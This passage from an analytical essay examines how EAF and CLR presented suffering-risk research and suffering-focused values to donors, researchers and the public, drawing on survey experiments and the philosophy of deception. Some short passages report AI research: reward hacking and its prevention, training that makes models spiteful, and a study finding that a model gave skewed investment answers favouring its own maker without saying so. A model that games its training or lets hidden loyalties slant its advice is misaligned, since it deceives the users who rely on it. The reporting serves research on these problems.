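By its own account, EAF had worked little with existential-risk researchers until 2018. In 2019 it ran three research workshops. The one most relevant to outside acceptance, held in the San Francisco Bay Area in May, brought together 21 researchers in AI safety and strategy for two and a half days. They included people from DeepMind, OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Participants rated the content 4.3 out of 5 and said attending was about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing.

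All these figures come from EAF. The ratings show that a group of well-placed researchers found a discussion of s-risks worthwhile. Such a discussion would have been harder to arrange if the subject had been taboo. But people who accept an invitation are already interested, and guests tend to rate their hosts generously. We also can't tell from the ratings what these researchers would have thought of a workshop that began with suffering-focused ethics.

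The May workshop was titled "Preventing disvalue from AI". EAF called the other two, in Berlin and near London, "S-risk research workshop". The Berlin event was for junior researchers, and the one near London was for both junior and more experienced people. "Disvalue" covers anything bad, so a researcher whose main concern is extinction might find that title more inviting. The choice looks like framing for a particular audience, but EAF did not offer the same event under both names, so the effect on attendance is unknown.

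The guidelines themselves are unlikely to have brought these researchers in, since EAF wrote its first version in March, only two months before the workshop, and Beckstead was still updating his in July. EAF said it had been trying to bridge the divide for four years by asking for feedback, visiting other groups and cutting back on public moral advocacy. If a change in presentation helped, it was probably this longer effort, part of which the guidelines put into writing.

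EAF also hoped for better coverage of s-risks in popular writing on the long-term future. Its examples were the job board run by 80,000 Hours and earlier edits to an article called "The Long-Term Future". In his private message to Knutsson, Torges had also mentioned input on Toby Ord's book. That input doesn't show that Ord was persuaded, and EAF did not identify the passages that changed. The phrase "previous edits" suggests that at least some of this happened before the guidelines were in use.

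People who accepted s-risks as a practical concern did not necessarily accept suffering-focused moral views. After EAF became CLR, someone complained on the EA Forum that an article featured among 80,000 Hours' key ideas treated the procreation asymmetry as puzzling and cited nobody who argues for it. This is one reader's complaint about one page, but it fits the terms of the exchange, since Beckstead's guidelines did not name suffering-focused views.

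More recently, AI companies have taken up some of CLR's research. According to CLR, for example, Anthropic found that inoculation prompting prevents reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training is scored, and the wider misbehaviour that can result. Engineers can test this technique without knowing that CLR studies malicious models partly because of s-risks. They have accepted a finding, which is easier than accepting the concern that prompted it.

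Two other funders, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute, supported work closer to the concern itself. They gave grants for CLR's unpublished research on the training conditions that make models spiteful, meaning inclined to harm others for its own sake. This is a reason to think that the technical framing helped win support, because an applicant can present spitefulness as a safety problem without any theory of how much suffering matters. CLR also received a record number of applications for its 2025 summer fellowship, but it hired only four fellows so that each would have enough supervision.

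### Universities

CLR paid for much of its visible presence in universities. The largest example is a grant of $251,060 to the University of Michigan in October 2021 for work by Michael Wellman, a professor of computer science. He was to study agents that bargain, using empirical game-theoretic analysis, which estimates through simulations how strategies fare against one another. The money paid for some of his time, a graduate student, part of a senior scientist's time, travel and computing.

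The fund's managers disagreed about the merit of this research but decided it was "a bet worth taking". They hoped the publications would lead researchers who train several AI agents together to pay more attention to bargaining. They also noted that Wellman had links with other AI safety organisations and took the risks of advanced AI seriously. The grant shows that a senior academic was willing to take money from an organisation that worked on s-risks, for a project he could justify on ordinary scientific grounds.

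The fund spent about $328,000 on the graduate studies of three people who worked on related questions, Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and Anthony DiGiovanni. These grants helped place researchers in respected departments, but they are evidence of CLR's opinion of the students, not of the departments' opinion of s-risks. Grants have since become rare, and between January 2025 and March 2026 the fund paid for only three projects, the largest at $5,000. CLR lost staff and gave community-building less attention in this period, so the drop may reflect its own capacity rather than less interest among academics.

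### Other explanations for the growth

Interest in AI risk has grown greatly since 2018, which would probably have brought more money and attention to s-risk research whatever its advocates said about their values. The research also changed. EAF's earlier writing included many essays on ethics, while its 2019 agenda drew on computer science, economics and political science. The later experiments are clearly useful to machine-learning researchers. New donors may have had other reasons to give, including an existing concern for suffering.

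Better research does not fully explain the wider acceptance in 2019. EAF admitted that it had fallen short of its goals for written output that year, though it was satisfied with its internal drafts and gave nine articles and working papers to workshop participants. Outsiders could not yet read most of the improved work, and the participants who could had already accepted an invitation. Personal contact and framing may therefore have mattered more at first, and research results more later.

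A comparison with similar groups would help to separate these causes. In an invented example, an s-risk group's income rises from $600,000 to $1.2 million after it changes its language, while the income of comparable AI safety groups that keep their language rises from $600,000 to $1 million. General growth would account for $400,000 of the s-risk group's increase, and the other $200,000 could come from better framing, better research or luck. Separating framing from research would require a group that improved its research but kept its old language, and EAF changed both at about the same time.

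An experiment would have been a cleaner test. EAF could have sent a draft paper to AI safety researchers, with a paragraph on suffering-focused ethics in half the copies, and counted how many people in each group agreed to comment. If 30 per cent of researchers would agree without the paragraph and 20 per cent with it, EAF would have needed about 290 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. It would have been hard to find that many, since EAF's main workshop drew 21 people from the field.

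The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) argues openly for suffering-focused ethics. Comparing the money and interest it has attracted with CLR's would be a weak test of whether restraint is needed, because the two differ in much more than their openness. CLR runs experiments on language models, while CRS mainly publishes on ethics and on the causes of s-risks, so donors and engineers would probably treat them differently even if both used the same words.

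The two organisations are also not independent. The December 2021 version of Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* lists Tobias Baumann, a co-founder of CRS, as a CLR trustee, and he was still helping to decide the CLR Fund's grants in March 2026. CLR also presents its values publicly, with "The case for suffering-focused ethics" listed under "Fundamentals" in its website's main menu. Each organisation may also affect how people see the other. For example, CLR's technical reputation could make CRS more respectable, which would hide a disadvantage of openness that CRS would face if it stood alone.

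### How ordinary people weigh suffering

Restraint would be more valuable if most people found suffering-focused views repellent. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence about this from nine experiments with 5,776 participants. One of its four authors worked at CLR and another at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, and it appeared in the psychology journal *Cognition*, so it is also an example of s-risk researchers publishing with mainstream academics.

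In the first experiment, 474 Americans considered an imaginary world of 1,000 people. Some always felt extreme happiness, like falling in love, and the others always felt extreme unhappiness, like torture. The researchers asked what percentage would have to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its non-existence. The average answer was about 75 per cent, or three happy people for each unhappy one. Other participants imagined that everyone spent part of their time in each state, and their average answer was almost the same.

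Torture may be more intense than falling in love, in which case these answers don't show that people give suffering extra moral weight. So in another experiment, the researchers described mild experiences and told 278 people that the good and bad ones were equally intense, meaning that anyone who went through an hour of each would regard the two hours together as neutral. The average participant still wanted about 62 per cent of people to be happy. But the most common answer was 51 per cent, and 37 per cent of participants answered either 50 or 51.

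A figure of 62 per cent corresponds to a normative exchange rate of about 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one. Ingrid, whose rate is 2, would require about 67 per cent, and Paul, whose rate is 100, just over 99 per cent. So the average participant gives suffering extra weight, but is much closer to Ingrid than to Paul. More than a third of participants give suffering little or no extra weight.

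These rates are less exact than they look. A further experiment with 356 people used a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss), with −1 and +1 meaning very mild unhappiness and happiness. The table compares the average answers with the percentages that fixed exchange rates would require.

| Who lives in the world | Average answer in Caviola and colleagues | Equal weights | Ingrid (rate 2) | Paul (rate 100) |
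|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy and extremely unhappy people | 72% | 50% | 67% | 99% |
| Mildly happy and mildly unhappy people | 65% | 50% | 67% | 99% |
| Mildly happy and extremely unhappy people | 82% | 99% | 99.5% | 99.99% |
| Extremely happy and mildly unhappy people | 62% | 1% | 2% | 50% |

When the happy people were in bliss and the unhappy people barely uncomfortable, participants asked for more happy people than Paul would. When the unhappy people were in the worst possible agony and the happy people only slightly happy, they asked for fewer than someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would. Nobody who weighs happiness against suffering at a fixed ratio would give both answers. Participants apparently noticed which feelings were stronger but did not multiply intensity by the number of people, and the average share of happy people they asked for stayed between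 about 60 and 80 per cent. The experiment with equal intensities is a better guide because it didn't require them to multiply.

People's answers also depend on the question. In a pilot study of 172 people, described in the paper's supplementary materials, participants could press a button to create a new world with 10 people who generally suffer and some number who are generally happy. The median participant wanted 1,000 happy people before pressing it. That is the same 100-to-1 ratio as Paul's, though the researchers did not equate the intensity of the happiness and the suffering. People may be more cautious when they imagine causing the suffering themselves.

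Another experiment found that people gave suffering no extra weight. Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people to imagine a world of a million people whose lives were neutral, and to say how much better or worse it would be with one more person. On a scale where 4 meant equally good, adding a person in bliss scored 5.06 and adding a person in misery scored 3.08, so participants judged the improvement and the harm to be nearly the same size. The researchers had predicted that the harm would seem larger. The result counts against the view, defended by many suffering-focused writers, that creating happy people is morally neutral.

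William MacAskill reported the symmetrical result in a book about the long-term future. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* objects that his summary is accurate for only one question in the survey. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* draws the opposite conclusion from the same paper, arguing that the public's average views support giving priority to preventing futures with large numbers of miserable beings. Both sides can quote the experiments selectively. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical*, an evaluator for The Unjournal, a project that publishes reviews of research, had only weak confidence in the symmetrical result and expected people's answers to depend on the options they were given.

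Other work also suggests the public is divided. *Reply to Aaron* (2023), part of a debate in the journal *Economics & Philosophy*, concludes that only some people share the intuition behind the procreation asymmetry. People who correctly answered simple but tricky arithmetic questions were more likely to reject it. In an earlier study by the economist Dean Spears, nearly 75 per cent of participants thought a child's prospective happiness and suffering both mattered to a couple's decision about having it, and only 15 per cent thought suffering alone did.

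S-risk advocates have another reason for care, because participants in the experiments sometimes preferred to add suffering people to an already miserable world if the newcomers suffered less and so raised the average. Participants favored the world with less total suffering more strongly after the researchers prompted them to reflect. Since s-risks are defined by the total amount of suffering, advocates may find it harder to convey why scale matters than to defend giving suffering modest extra weight.

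These answers suggest that a mild statement like CLR's, that happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering, would not shock most people. Strict negative utilitarianism probably would, because it gives no weight to happiness, which nearly all participants counted. However, the participants were judging imaginary worlds, not organisations asking for money or trust.

### Whether stating values costs trust

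*Values in environmental research* (Elliott, McCright and colleagues, 2017) tested more directly what happens when a scientist states personal values. Its two online experiments in the United States concerned bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in plastics whose health effects scientists dispute. In the first, 494 people read the final slide of a talk by a fictional Dr Spence, who concluded either that BPA harms people or that it does not. In some versions he also said that economic growth or public health should be a top national priority. In the second experiment, with 482 other people, he recommended stronger or weaker regulation instead.

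Participants then rated their trust in Dr Spence from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, a statement favouring economic growth reduced trust by an average of 0.89 points, and one favouring public health reduced it by 0.46. In the second, the growth statement reduced trust by 1.05 points, while the effect of the public-health statement was too small to distinguish from chance. No subgroup trusted him significantly more for stating his values, not even those who shared them.

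In the first experiment, participants who put public health first trusted Dr Spence less when he said he shared this priority and then concluded that BPA was harmful. They seem to have suspected that his values had produced the finding. When he recommended stronger regulation in the second experiment, the same statement did not significantly reduce trust. A suffering-focused researcher who is open about their values therefore risks losing more trust when forecasting a miserable future than when arguing that people should work to prevent vast suffering, because readers expect values to influence a recommendation more than a forecast.

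However, the general penalty may not be real. In October 2021 other researchers repeated the first experiment with 988 Americans from a different recruitment service, using a better-tested measure of trustworthiness. Scientists who stated their values scored 4.94 out of 7 and those who didn't scored 5.05, a difference that could easily be chance. Analyzed the same way, the original data show a drop of about half a point. The second sample was twice as large, so its result deserves more weight, though a penalty of up to about a quarter of a point is still possible.

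Dr Spence's stated values still mattered in the repeated experiment. He scored about 0.6 points higher when he named public health than when he named economic growth, whether or not participants shared his priority, and about a point higher when he found that BPA was harmful. So warnings and protective motives may earn trust, which is encouraging for people who want to prevent suffering. But public health is familiar and popular, and a reader who learns that Paul would prefer an empty universe to a large, mostly happy one may not see his motive as protective.

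Another experiment, *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (*Environmental Communication*, 2017), used a randomised national survey and found no significant sign that scientists lose credibility by supporting particular views and policies. It tested the effect of public advocacy rather than of announcing personal values, but it too suggests that people can tolerate scientists who take sides.

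These participants were all members of the public, but EAF mainly wanted the trust of donors and AI safety researchers, who know the arguments about extinction and have their own views on the future. Open Philanthropy's page about its grant is better evidence of how such people reacted. It shows that one influential funder disliked some of EAF's earlier communication, but it doesn't show whether a short, honest statement of EAF's values would have put that funder off.

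Silence also had an advantage in the experiments that it seldom has in real life. When Dr Spence kept his values to himself, nobody told the participants that he had any, so his silence could not reduce their trust in him. If a researcher has years of ethical essays online, people may find them and trust the researcher less for staying silent.

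## Whether the framing hid the field's values

CLR has not kept its values secret. It first published its argument for suffering-focused ethics in 2016, and the essay was still publicly available in the summer of 2026. But CLR has made those values harder to come across by accident. It was frankest with donors in 2019, now describes its values more mildly to casual visitors, and rarely mentions them in technical papers. Most of this is ordinary selective emphasis. The charge of misleading people is strongest when applied to the advice to leave out pessimism and to the months when the 2019 guidelines circulated privately.

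### One organisation, several audiences

In *Our Mission*, an old page that CLR has kept as a snapshot, Gloor wrote that FRI's primary ethical focus was "the reduction of involuntary suffering (Suffering-Focused Ethics, SFE)". He mentioned s-risks by name, gave torture and severe depression as examples of extreme suffering, and asked readers to picture something like factory farming scaled up with space travel and superhuman AI.

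The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) kept much of Gloor's wording on its current "About us" page, including the view that happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering. It dropped the name of the moral view, the examples, the term "s-risk" and the goal of a future with as little involuntary suffering as possible. It also dropped his statement that the staff valued happiness, flourishing and people's life goals. Someone who reads only the current page learns less about both how CLR differs from other AI safety groups and what it shares with them. If CLR had only wanted to look more conventional, it would have kept the statement about what its staff valued.

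The Center on Long-Term Risk is more direct elsewhere on its site. In a short text summary of the site, it describes itself as a charity researching how to reduce "risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)".

In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk's main menu still listed its case for suffering-focused ethics under "Fundamentals", above two introductions to s-risks. By June the center had removed the whole group. This may only have been a tidy-up, since it had also removed links to a superseded research agenda and to a page on priority areas that it now calls outdated, and had added its two current agendas. The center's essay, *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), stayed online. Staff had last updated it in August 2019, five months after EAF drafted its guidelines, which suggests that they did not think the guidelines required them to abandon it. But it is now one of about 140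 items on the research page, where few people will find it unless they are looking for it.

The donor appeals changed more. In its appeal for 2020, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) said people should give to it if they wanted to improve the long-term future, thought its work on AI or other causes was pressing enough, and met at least one of three further conditions, such as giving "significant credence" to some form of suffering-focused ethics. EAF recommended that everyone else give to a donor lottery or to EA Funds, which support other causes.

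The Center on Long-Term Risk set no such conditions in its December 2025 appeal. The appeal opened by saying that the Center worked to reduce s-risks, but it never spelled out the abbreviation or used the word "suffering". Most readers were probably existing supporters who knew the term, and the appeal linked to a page of donors' common questions. A newcomer would have understood "worst-case risks" but may have wondered why the charity was interested in spiteful language models.

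The 2020 research agenda on cooperation and conflict was written mainly for AI safety researchers and secondarily for academics. In its preface, the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote that it was particularly concerned with s-risks but thought the agenda's questions were worthwhile from a range of moral views. It didn't say which moral view it held. The introduction, which uses the Center's old name, the Effective Altruism Foundation, opens with AI's possible effect on the "long-run trajectory of civilization", a concern that most longtermists share.

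Because the preface explained why CLR had chosen these questions, readers could debate how useful the research was on different moral views. An editor of the Alignment Newsletter, which summarises AI safety research, wrote that the agenda made sense for people who think s-risks far outweigh existential risks, but that on other moral views he expected other technical research to do more good. His colleague was more enthusiastic, because cooperation between AI systems seemed useful on most value systems. Another reader asked whether a focus on s-risks led to different technical goals. Clifton replied that it changed priorities within AI safety, and that he had tried to choose directions that people with other concerns would also value.

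Event titles also vary with the audience. EAF used "disvalue" rather than "s-risk" in the title of its 2019 workshop for outside researchers. But its appeal listed the event as one of three workshops on s-risks, so readers of the appeal could see what the guests had discussed. In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) announced an online course called "SPI Fundamentals Program" (SPI stands for safe Pareto improvements). CLR described the course as training for people who want to prevent catastrophic AI conflict, and in the same update invited researchers to work on "s-risk areas".

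### How a motive drops out of a technical idea

CLR's best-known theoretical idea shows how this happens in academic papers. Caspar Oesterheld proposed "surrogate goals" in unpublished work at the institute in 2016, and Baumann published the idea a year later on a website about s-risks. Suppose an extortionist threatens to torment a thousand digital minds unless an AI system hands over some resources. If the system's designers have made it care exactly as much about preserving a worthless file as about preventing that torment, the extortionist can threaten to delete the file instead. This threat would be just as effective, but nobody would suffer if he carried it out.

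Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer later gave the idea a more general and rigorous form, the safe Pareto improvement. Their abstract begins with players who delegate a game to representatives. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé, concerns players who submit computer programs that can read one another's code. The programs first play as they would have anyway. If the result is wasteful, they "renegotiate" and replace it with one that is better for everyone. The paper proves that, under mild conditions on players' beliefs, each player prefers to use a program that can renegotiate. Its abstract does not mention s-risks or suffering.

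A reader can sometimes trace a paper's connection to work on suffering risks. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) discloses in its acknowledgments that one author did part of the research as an intern at CLR and that CLR supported another. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), a paper on safe Pareto improvements, cites Baumann's essay and Clifton's agenda. But Oesterheld's funding for that paper came from a fellowship for research on existential risk from AI, so a reader who checked only the funding would associate the paper with that cause.

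The abstracts on the research page of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) suggest that authors mention s-risks when s-risks are the subject, as Sotala and Gloor do. In 2026 *Nature* published a study of models trained to write insecure code, which had authors from several organisations. Its abstract mentions misalignment but not s-risks. Warncke's agenda for the same line of research begins with CLR's mission of reducing s-risks.

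In the table, the entries for papers refer to their abstracts.

| Document | Main readers | S-risks | Suffering-focused values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloor's mission page, before 2020 | Visitors | Named and explained | Named and explained |
| Effective Altruism Foundation, appeal for 2020 | Donors | Named and explained | Named among the reasons to give |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, appeal of December 2025 | Donors | Abbreviation only | Absent |
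| Center on Long-Term Risk, "About us", 2026 | Visitors | "Worst-case risks" | Described but not named |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, menu, April 2026 | Visitors | Two introductions | Link to the essay |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, menu, June 2026 | Visitors | No introduction | No link |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, preface to the 2020 agenda | Researchers | Named as the motive | Absent; refers to a range of moral views |
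| Workshop of May 2019 | Outside researchers | "Disvalue" in the title | Absent from the title |
| Sotala and Gloor (2017) | Academics | Named | Absent |
| *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* | Academics | Absent | Absent |

EAF and CLR have named s-risks much more readily than the moral view behind their concern. The Center for Reducing Suffering says on its "about" page that it prioritizes s-risks because it aims to reduce suffering as much as it can in expectation. CLR no longer makes that connection on its "About us" page. It still describes its values there, so readers who see only a paper, a course or a funding appeal miss the most.

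### The same question for existential risk

Researchers who worry mainly about extinction also make moral assumptions, and they don't always state them. Cremer and Kemp, who worked at two of the field's main centres, in Oxford and Cambridge, make this criticism in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They describe a dominant "techno-utopian approach" that combines the beliefs that technology could lead to posthuman beings with better lives, that the right aim is as much total well-being as possible, and that the far future matters overwhelmingly.

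Cremer and Kemp compare two definitions of existential risk. Nick Bostrom's refers to the loss of humanity's potential for "desirable future development", which he makes clear includes reaching technological maturity, the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Toby Ord's refers only to humanity's long-term potential, and he would have people decide later, in a "Long Reflection", what that potential is. Ord's definition looks more neutral, but Cremer and Kemp think Bostrom's is more transparent in one respect, because a reader who rejects his vision can see it and allow for it.

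Cremer and Kemp find the same vision in how Ord applies his definition. He counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, but someone who cares more about equality or virtue than about technology might not. Bostrom's original definition counts both extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of fair, sustainable life without major technological progress as existential catastrophes. They write that researchers who try to be neutral can mask values in this way without noticing.

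Cremer and Kemp accept that people with very different moral views can agree that extinction would be terrible, so a researcher who studies asteroid impacts has few moral assumptions to disclose. Hidden assumptions matter more when researchers call a stagnant but contented future a catastrophe, or say that preventing existential risk should come before helping people alive now.

"Worst-case risks" and "disvalue" are open to the same criticism as "potential". Readers can't tell which case is the worst unless they know how the writer weighs suffering against other losses. "S-risk" names what its users want to prevent, once readers know what the abbreviation means. By Cremer and Kemp's standard, CLR became less transparent when it adopted the broader term. Ord's field has used a broad term for much longer and with far larger budgets, but it probably gets fewer complaints because more of its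 readers share its assumptions.

Cremer and Kemp's remedy also partly supports technical framing. They want researchers to state their assumptions and to study the causes of catastrophes separately from the ethics of extinction and of different futures. Under that rule, a proof about bargaining programs can leave out ethics, but an organisation that says preventing AI conflict should come before other work has to address ethics, because the ranking depends on its values.

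### When emphasis becomes deception

A speaker lies by saying something she believes is false while vouching for its truth. She misleads by giving her listener a false belief without saying anything false, and she withholds information by leaving her listener without a true belief.

The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that misleading is generally no better than lying, though many people think it is. In one of her examples, a man who wants to kill a guest with a peanut allergy cooks with peanut oil and truthfully tells her that he has put no peanuts in the food. Avoiding a lie doesn't make him any less wicked. If Saul is right, a rule against false statements, like the one in EAF's guidelines, isn't enough to judge whether a text is honest, because it also matters what the writer expected readers to believe.

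Withholding information is harder to judge, because people leave most of what they know unsaid. It becomes misleading when the listener has reason to expect to be told. A seller who praises a car's engine and paintwork but doesn't mention its failing brakes encourages the buyer to assume they work, while a stranger who admires the car in the street does not.

John Rawls gave a reason to think selective argument can be respectful. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he held that citizens who disagree deeply about religion and morality should justify fundamental political decisions to one another with reasons they could all reasonably accept. He expected speakers to sincerely believe those reasons were sufficient. In a later essay, he also allowed them to argue from other people's premises if they admitted they didn't share them. This supports CLR's practice of arguing that AI conflict is bad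 on nearly every moral view. It doesn't support asking a philosopher to leave pessimism out of a journal article, because Rawls's restriction covers official politics and doesn't limit academic debate.

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick argued that on utilitarian principles it may be right to do, and to recommend privately, what it would be wrong to advocate openly. He added that utilitarians should keep this conclusion itself fairly quiet. Bernard Williams called such views "Government House utilitarianism", after colonial officials who ruled by principles they did not disclose to the people they governed.

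Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in the journal *Ratio* in 2010. They argued that if the rightness of an act depends on its consequences, and publicity changes the consequences, then some acts will be right only when they stay secret. The philosopher Brad Hooker replied in the same journal that moral principles should be ones people can openly justify to one another, and that most people would find such duplicity wrong even when it did some good. Someone who accepts de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument still has to show, in each case, that secrecy produced better results than openness would have.

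### A technical paper that is silent about its motive

Leaving the authors' ethics out of a paper about renegotiating programs is a harmless kind of withholding, because it is unlikely to give any reader a false belief. Anyone can check the proof, and it would be just as valid if the authors cared only about corporate mergers. Academic convention requires authors to disclose who funded them, as the 2021 paper does, but not their moral reasons for choosing a problem.

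The best objection is that values can affect a researcher's answers as well as her choice of questions. Collaborators of the Center on Long-Term Risk have studied this problem in AI systems. In *Value Leakage* (2026), which the center lists among its research outputs, Jan Betley, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested whether language models' values influence their answers to practical questions without the models disclosing it. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, which made the model, than when it was OpenAI. The researchers consider such influence likely to mislead.

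People can presumably do the same. Someone who thinks AI conflict is among the largest sources of future suffering might overestimate how likely AI systems are to fight, and readers can't check a forecast the way they can check a proof. The defence is therefore strong for theorems and repeatable experiments but weaker for forecasts.

It also weakens when researchers move from reporting results to making requests. In 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) began drafting policies that AI companies could adopt to make safe Pareto improvements more likely. A company might reasonably want to know what its advisers hope to achieve. But if the arrangements work as they should in theory, the company is better off by its own standards, and the reason it shares with its advisers is sufficient. CLR acknowledged that some attempts to promote these arrangements might undermine them.

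### A donor appeal

Donors need to know more than the readers of a proof, because they rely on a charity's judgement about what matters most. In the earlier example, Ingrid valued the alignment project five times as highly as the worst-case project that Paul preferred. Paul can truthfully tell her that nearly every moral view favours preventing the worst outcomes. That is reason enough for her to welcome his project, but not to fund it ahead of the alignment project. If she gives him money because she assumes his priorities reflect values like hers, it does only a fifth of the good, by her own values, that it could have done.

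EAF's appeal for 2020 largely avoids hiding its values. Readers could see that suffering-focused ethics was one of the main reasons to give, that there were others, and where to send their money if none of them was persuasive. But the appeal didn't include how strongly the staff held the view or how far it guided their choices. Donors to EAF's fund had learned in 2018 that one of its managers would prefer extinction to a vast and mostly happy future, and they learned this only because a reader asked him.

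The 2025 appeal is easier to criticise because it offers no such guidance. In its defence, a short annual review is written for people who already follow the organisation, the appeal links to CLR's website, and a list of moral conditions might put off people who would support the work because it is neglected. This is a good reason not to make agreement a condition of support, but a weaker one for leaving out the word "suffering", which would have taken one line and told newcomers what the money was for.

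### Advice to leave out pessimism

The best defence of this advice is that writers don't have to tell readers how good or bad they expect the future to be. EAF also gave the advice partly because it feared violence, and its honesty rule still applied. If Paul decides on his own to write about sentience tests and not about his expectations, he has done nothing wrong.

EAF gave the same advice to many people at once, which could mislead readers about what informed people think, even if nobody said anything false. Suppose 20 people write about the long-term future, and six of them think it will be bad overall. If everybody is open, a reader finds that 30 per cent are pessimists. If five of the six follow the advice while the optimists carry on as before, the reader finds one pessimist among the 15 who give an opinion, or about 7 per cent.

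This matters more because EAF also suggested that writers who do discuss pessimism should, where appropriate, mention how widely effective altruists accept the opposing arguments. The advice to stay silent makes that acceptance look wider than it is. Readers who knew about the advice could allow for it, as scientists allow for journals' tendency to reject studies that find no effect. But most readers could not have known about it until December 2019, and since then they have had to come across the guidelines to find out. This choice comes closest to deception of all those in dispute, although EAF's stated motive was to prevent violence, and there is no sign that it wanted to misrepresent what people believed.

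### Guidelines in private circulation

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) could reasonably have tried its guidelines on a few authors before publishing them, as organisations do with most drafts. Discussing in public how to avoid inspiring someone to end the world also draws attention to the possibility. EAF said it was planning a general update at the end of the year, so it did not mean to conceal its efforts indefinitely. It also did not have a secret morality of the kind Sidgwick described, because it told authors privately that violence was wrong and likely to backfire, and told everyone the same thing when it published the text.

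But the guidelines were meant to influence what the public read, so readers had an interest in knowing about them, as Knutsson argued when he disclosed the arrangement. Beckstead did not intend to publish his half either, so optimists' readers were equally unaware that an agreement was behind the new attention to flawed futures.

The consequentialist argument for secrecy does not help much here either. It depends on showing that publication would cause harm, and EAF reported none after it released the guidelines.

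Secrecy seems to have made the bargain look worse than it was. One reader of EAF's plans for 2020 had known only about EAF's half and thought it "a fairly one-sided compromise" in return for grants. When he learned that Beckstead had written a counterpart, he called it "a pretty good deal overall". His later complaint about asymmetry was milder than his first impression. EAF then published both documents.

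## Whether vivid descriptions of suffering help or harm

The 2019 guidelines advised writers to limit graphic passages because they might provoke rash decisions and distort readers' sense of what is likely. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on frightening messages, most of them about personal health. On average such messages persuade people, especially when they suggest something useful to do, and there is little sign that strong warnings backfire. But these experiments are a weaker guide to messages about beings who don't exist yet, and they could hardly detect the rare dangerous reader EAF had in mind.

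### A talk that opened with fiction

Max Daniel's 2017 talk, which opened with a scene from *Black Mirror*, is the best-documented case of an s-risk advocate choosing a vivid opening. In the scene, an operator named Matt speeds up time for Greta, an uploaded mind, because she refuses to run her owner's smart home. Daniel later used the scene to argue that artificial minds might be able to suffer, and that people can cause severe suffering without wanting it for its own sake, since Matt only wanted obedience. He also acknowledged that the story was not an s-risk, because Greta is a single victim and an s-risk involves vast numbers.

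Daniel's disclaimer that the scene was virtually certain never to happen comes from the written version. In the talk, according to the transcript, *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, he called it only "quite unlikely", reasoning that no scenario people imagine now will happen in exactly that form.

When Daniel posted the text online, a reader complained of having to scroll a long way to find out what an s-risk was. The reader had lost interest by then, mainly because "generalizing from fiction is not useful". Daniel pointed out that the first sentence below the title slide already explained the term, but he added a paragraph at the top with the definition and a link to a more detailed article. This didn't address the objection to fiction, because he kept the story.

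The audience in Boston had a different complaint. In the question session, several people asked whether there were any s-risks they could visualise apart from those involving AI and uploaded brains. Some wondered how anyone could work on a problem without a concrete idea of how it might arise. The vivid story they had just heard described what solitary confinement would be like for Greta, but they wanted to know how suffering could spread across a civilisation. Daniel answered with a comparison to the animal industry, saying that people pursuing economic goals might misuse some new technology and cause enormous suffering because they didn't care enough about the consequences.

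Other s-risk writers have used both approaches. On his website, Baumann introduces his book with *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Black Mirror*, then promises to concentrate on s-risks that are realistic and avoidable. The Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide uses factory farming as its precedent. The number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from at least 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020, and the guide suggests that factory farming plausibly caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. Readers can't dismiss factory farming as fiction, but those who don't think chickens suffer much will not find the comparison frightening, and a count of deaths does not describe the animals' lives.

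### What concrete detail adds

The main argument for vividness, which the guidelines accept, is that words like "severe" and "astronomical" don't tell readers how bad an experience is.

Writers can sometimes convey how severe suffering is without describing it. When a questioner suggested that beings with terrible lives might still prefer to exist, Daniel asked the audience to choose between an hour of sleep and an hour of torture. Nearly everybody would choose sleep, in which they feel nothing. The comparison takes one sentence, includes no physical detail, and relies on readers' own preferences instead of the writer's description.

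Concrete detail may also correct a bias. Daniel reminded his audience that people tend to judge an event's probability by how easily they can recall an example, so they are likely to underestimate events with no precedent. He admitted that he had at first found such ideas absurd. A scenario gives readers something to recall, which could make their estimate more accurate if it was too low.

The same mechanism can push estimates too high. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance that people will create vast numbers of artificial minds that suffer. For those minds to be like Greta, they would also have to be copies of particular humans (say one chance in five), work as household assistants (one in ten) and have operators who punish them by speeding up their time (one in twenty). The chance of all this is one in 20,000. Each detail makes the story easier to imagine but less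 likely to come true. A reader who confuses the story with the general risk may therefore dismiss a 5 per cent risk as a television plot, or come to expect the events of the plot to happen.

Drawing on fiction also makes suffering risks easier for critics to misrepresent. Daniel recalled that people used to misrepresent worries about superintelligent AI as being about *The Terminator*. The field overcame this, and he took comfort from Bill Gates's endorsement of a book that discusses suffering in simulated minds. But a speaker who begins with a television drama makes the same response more likely.

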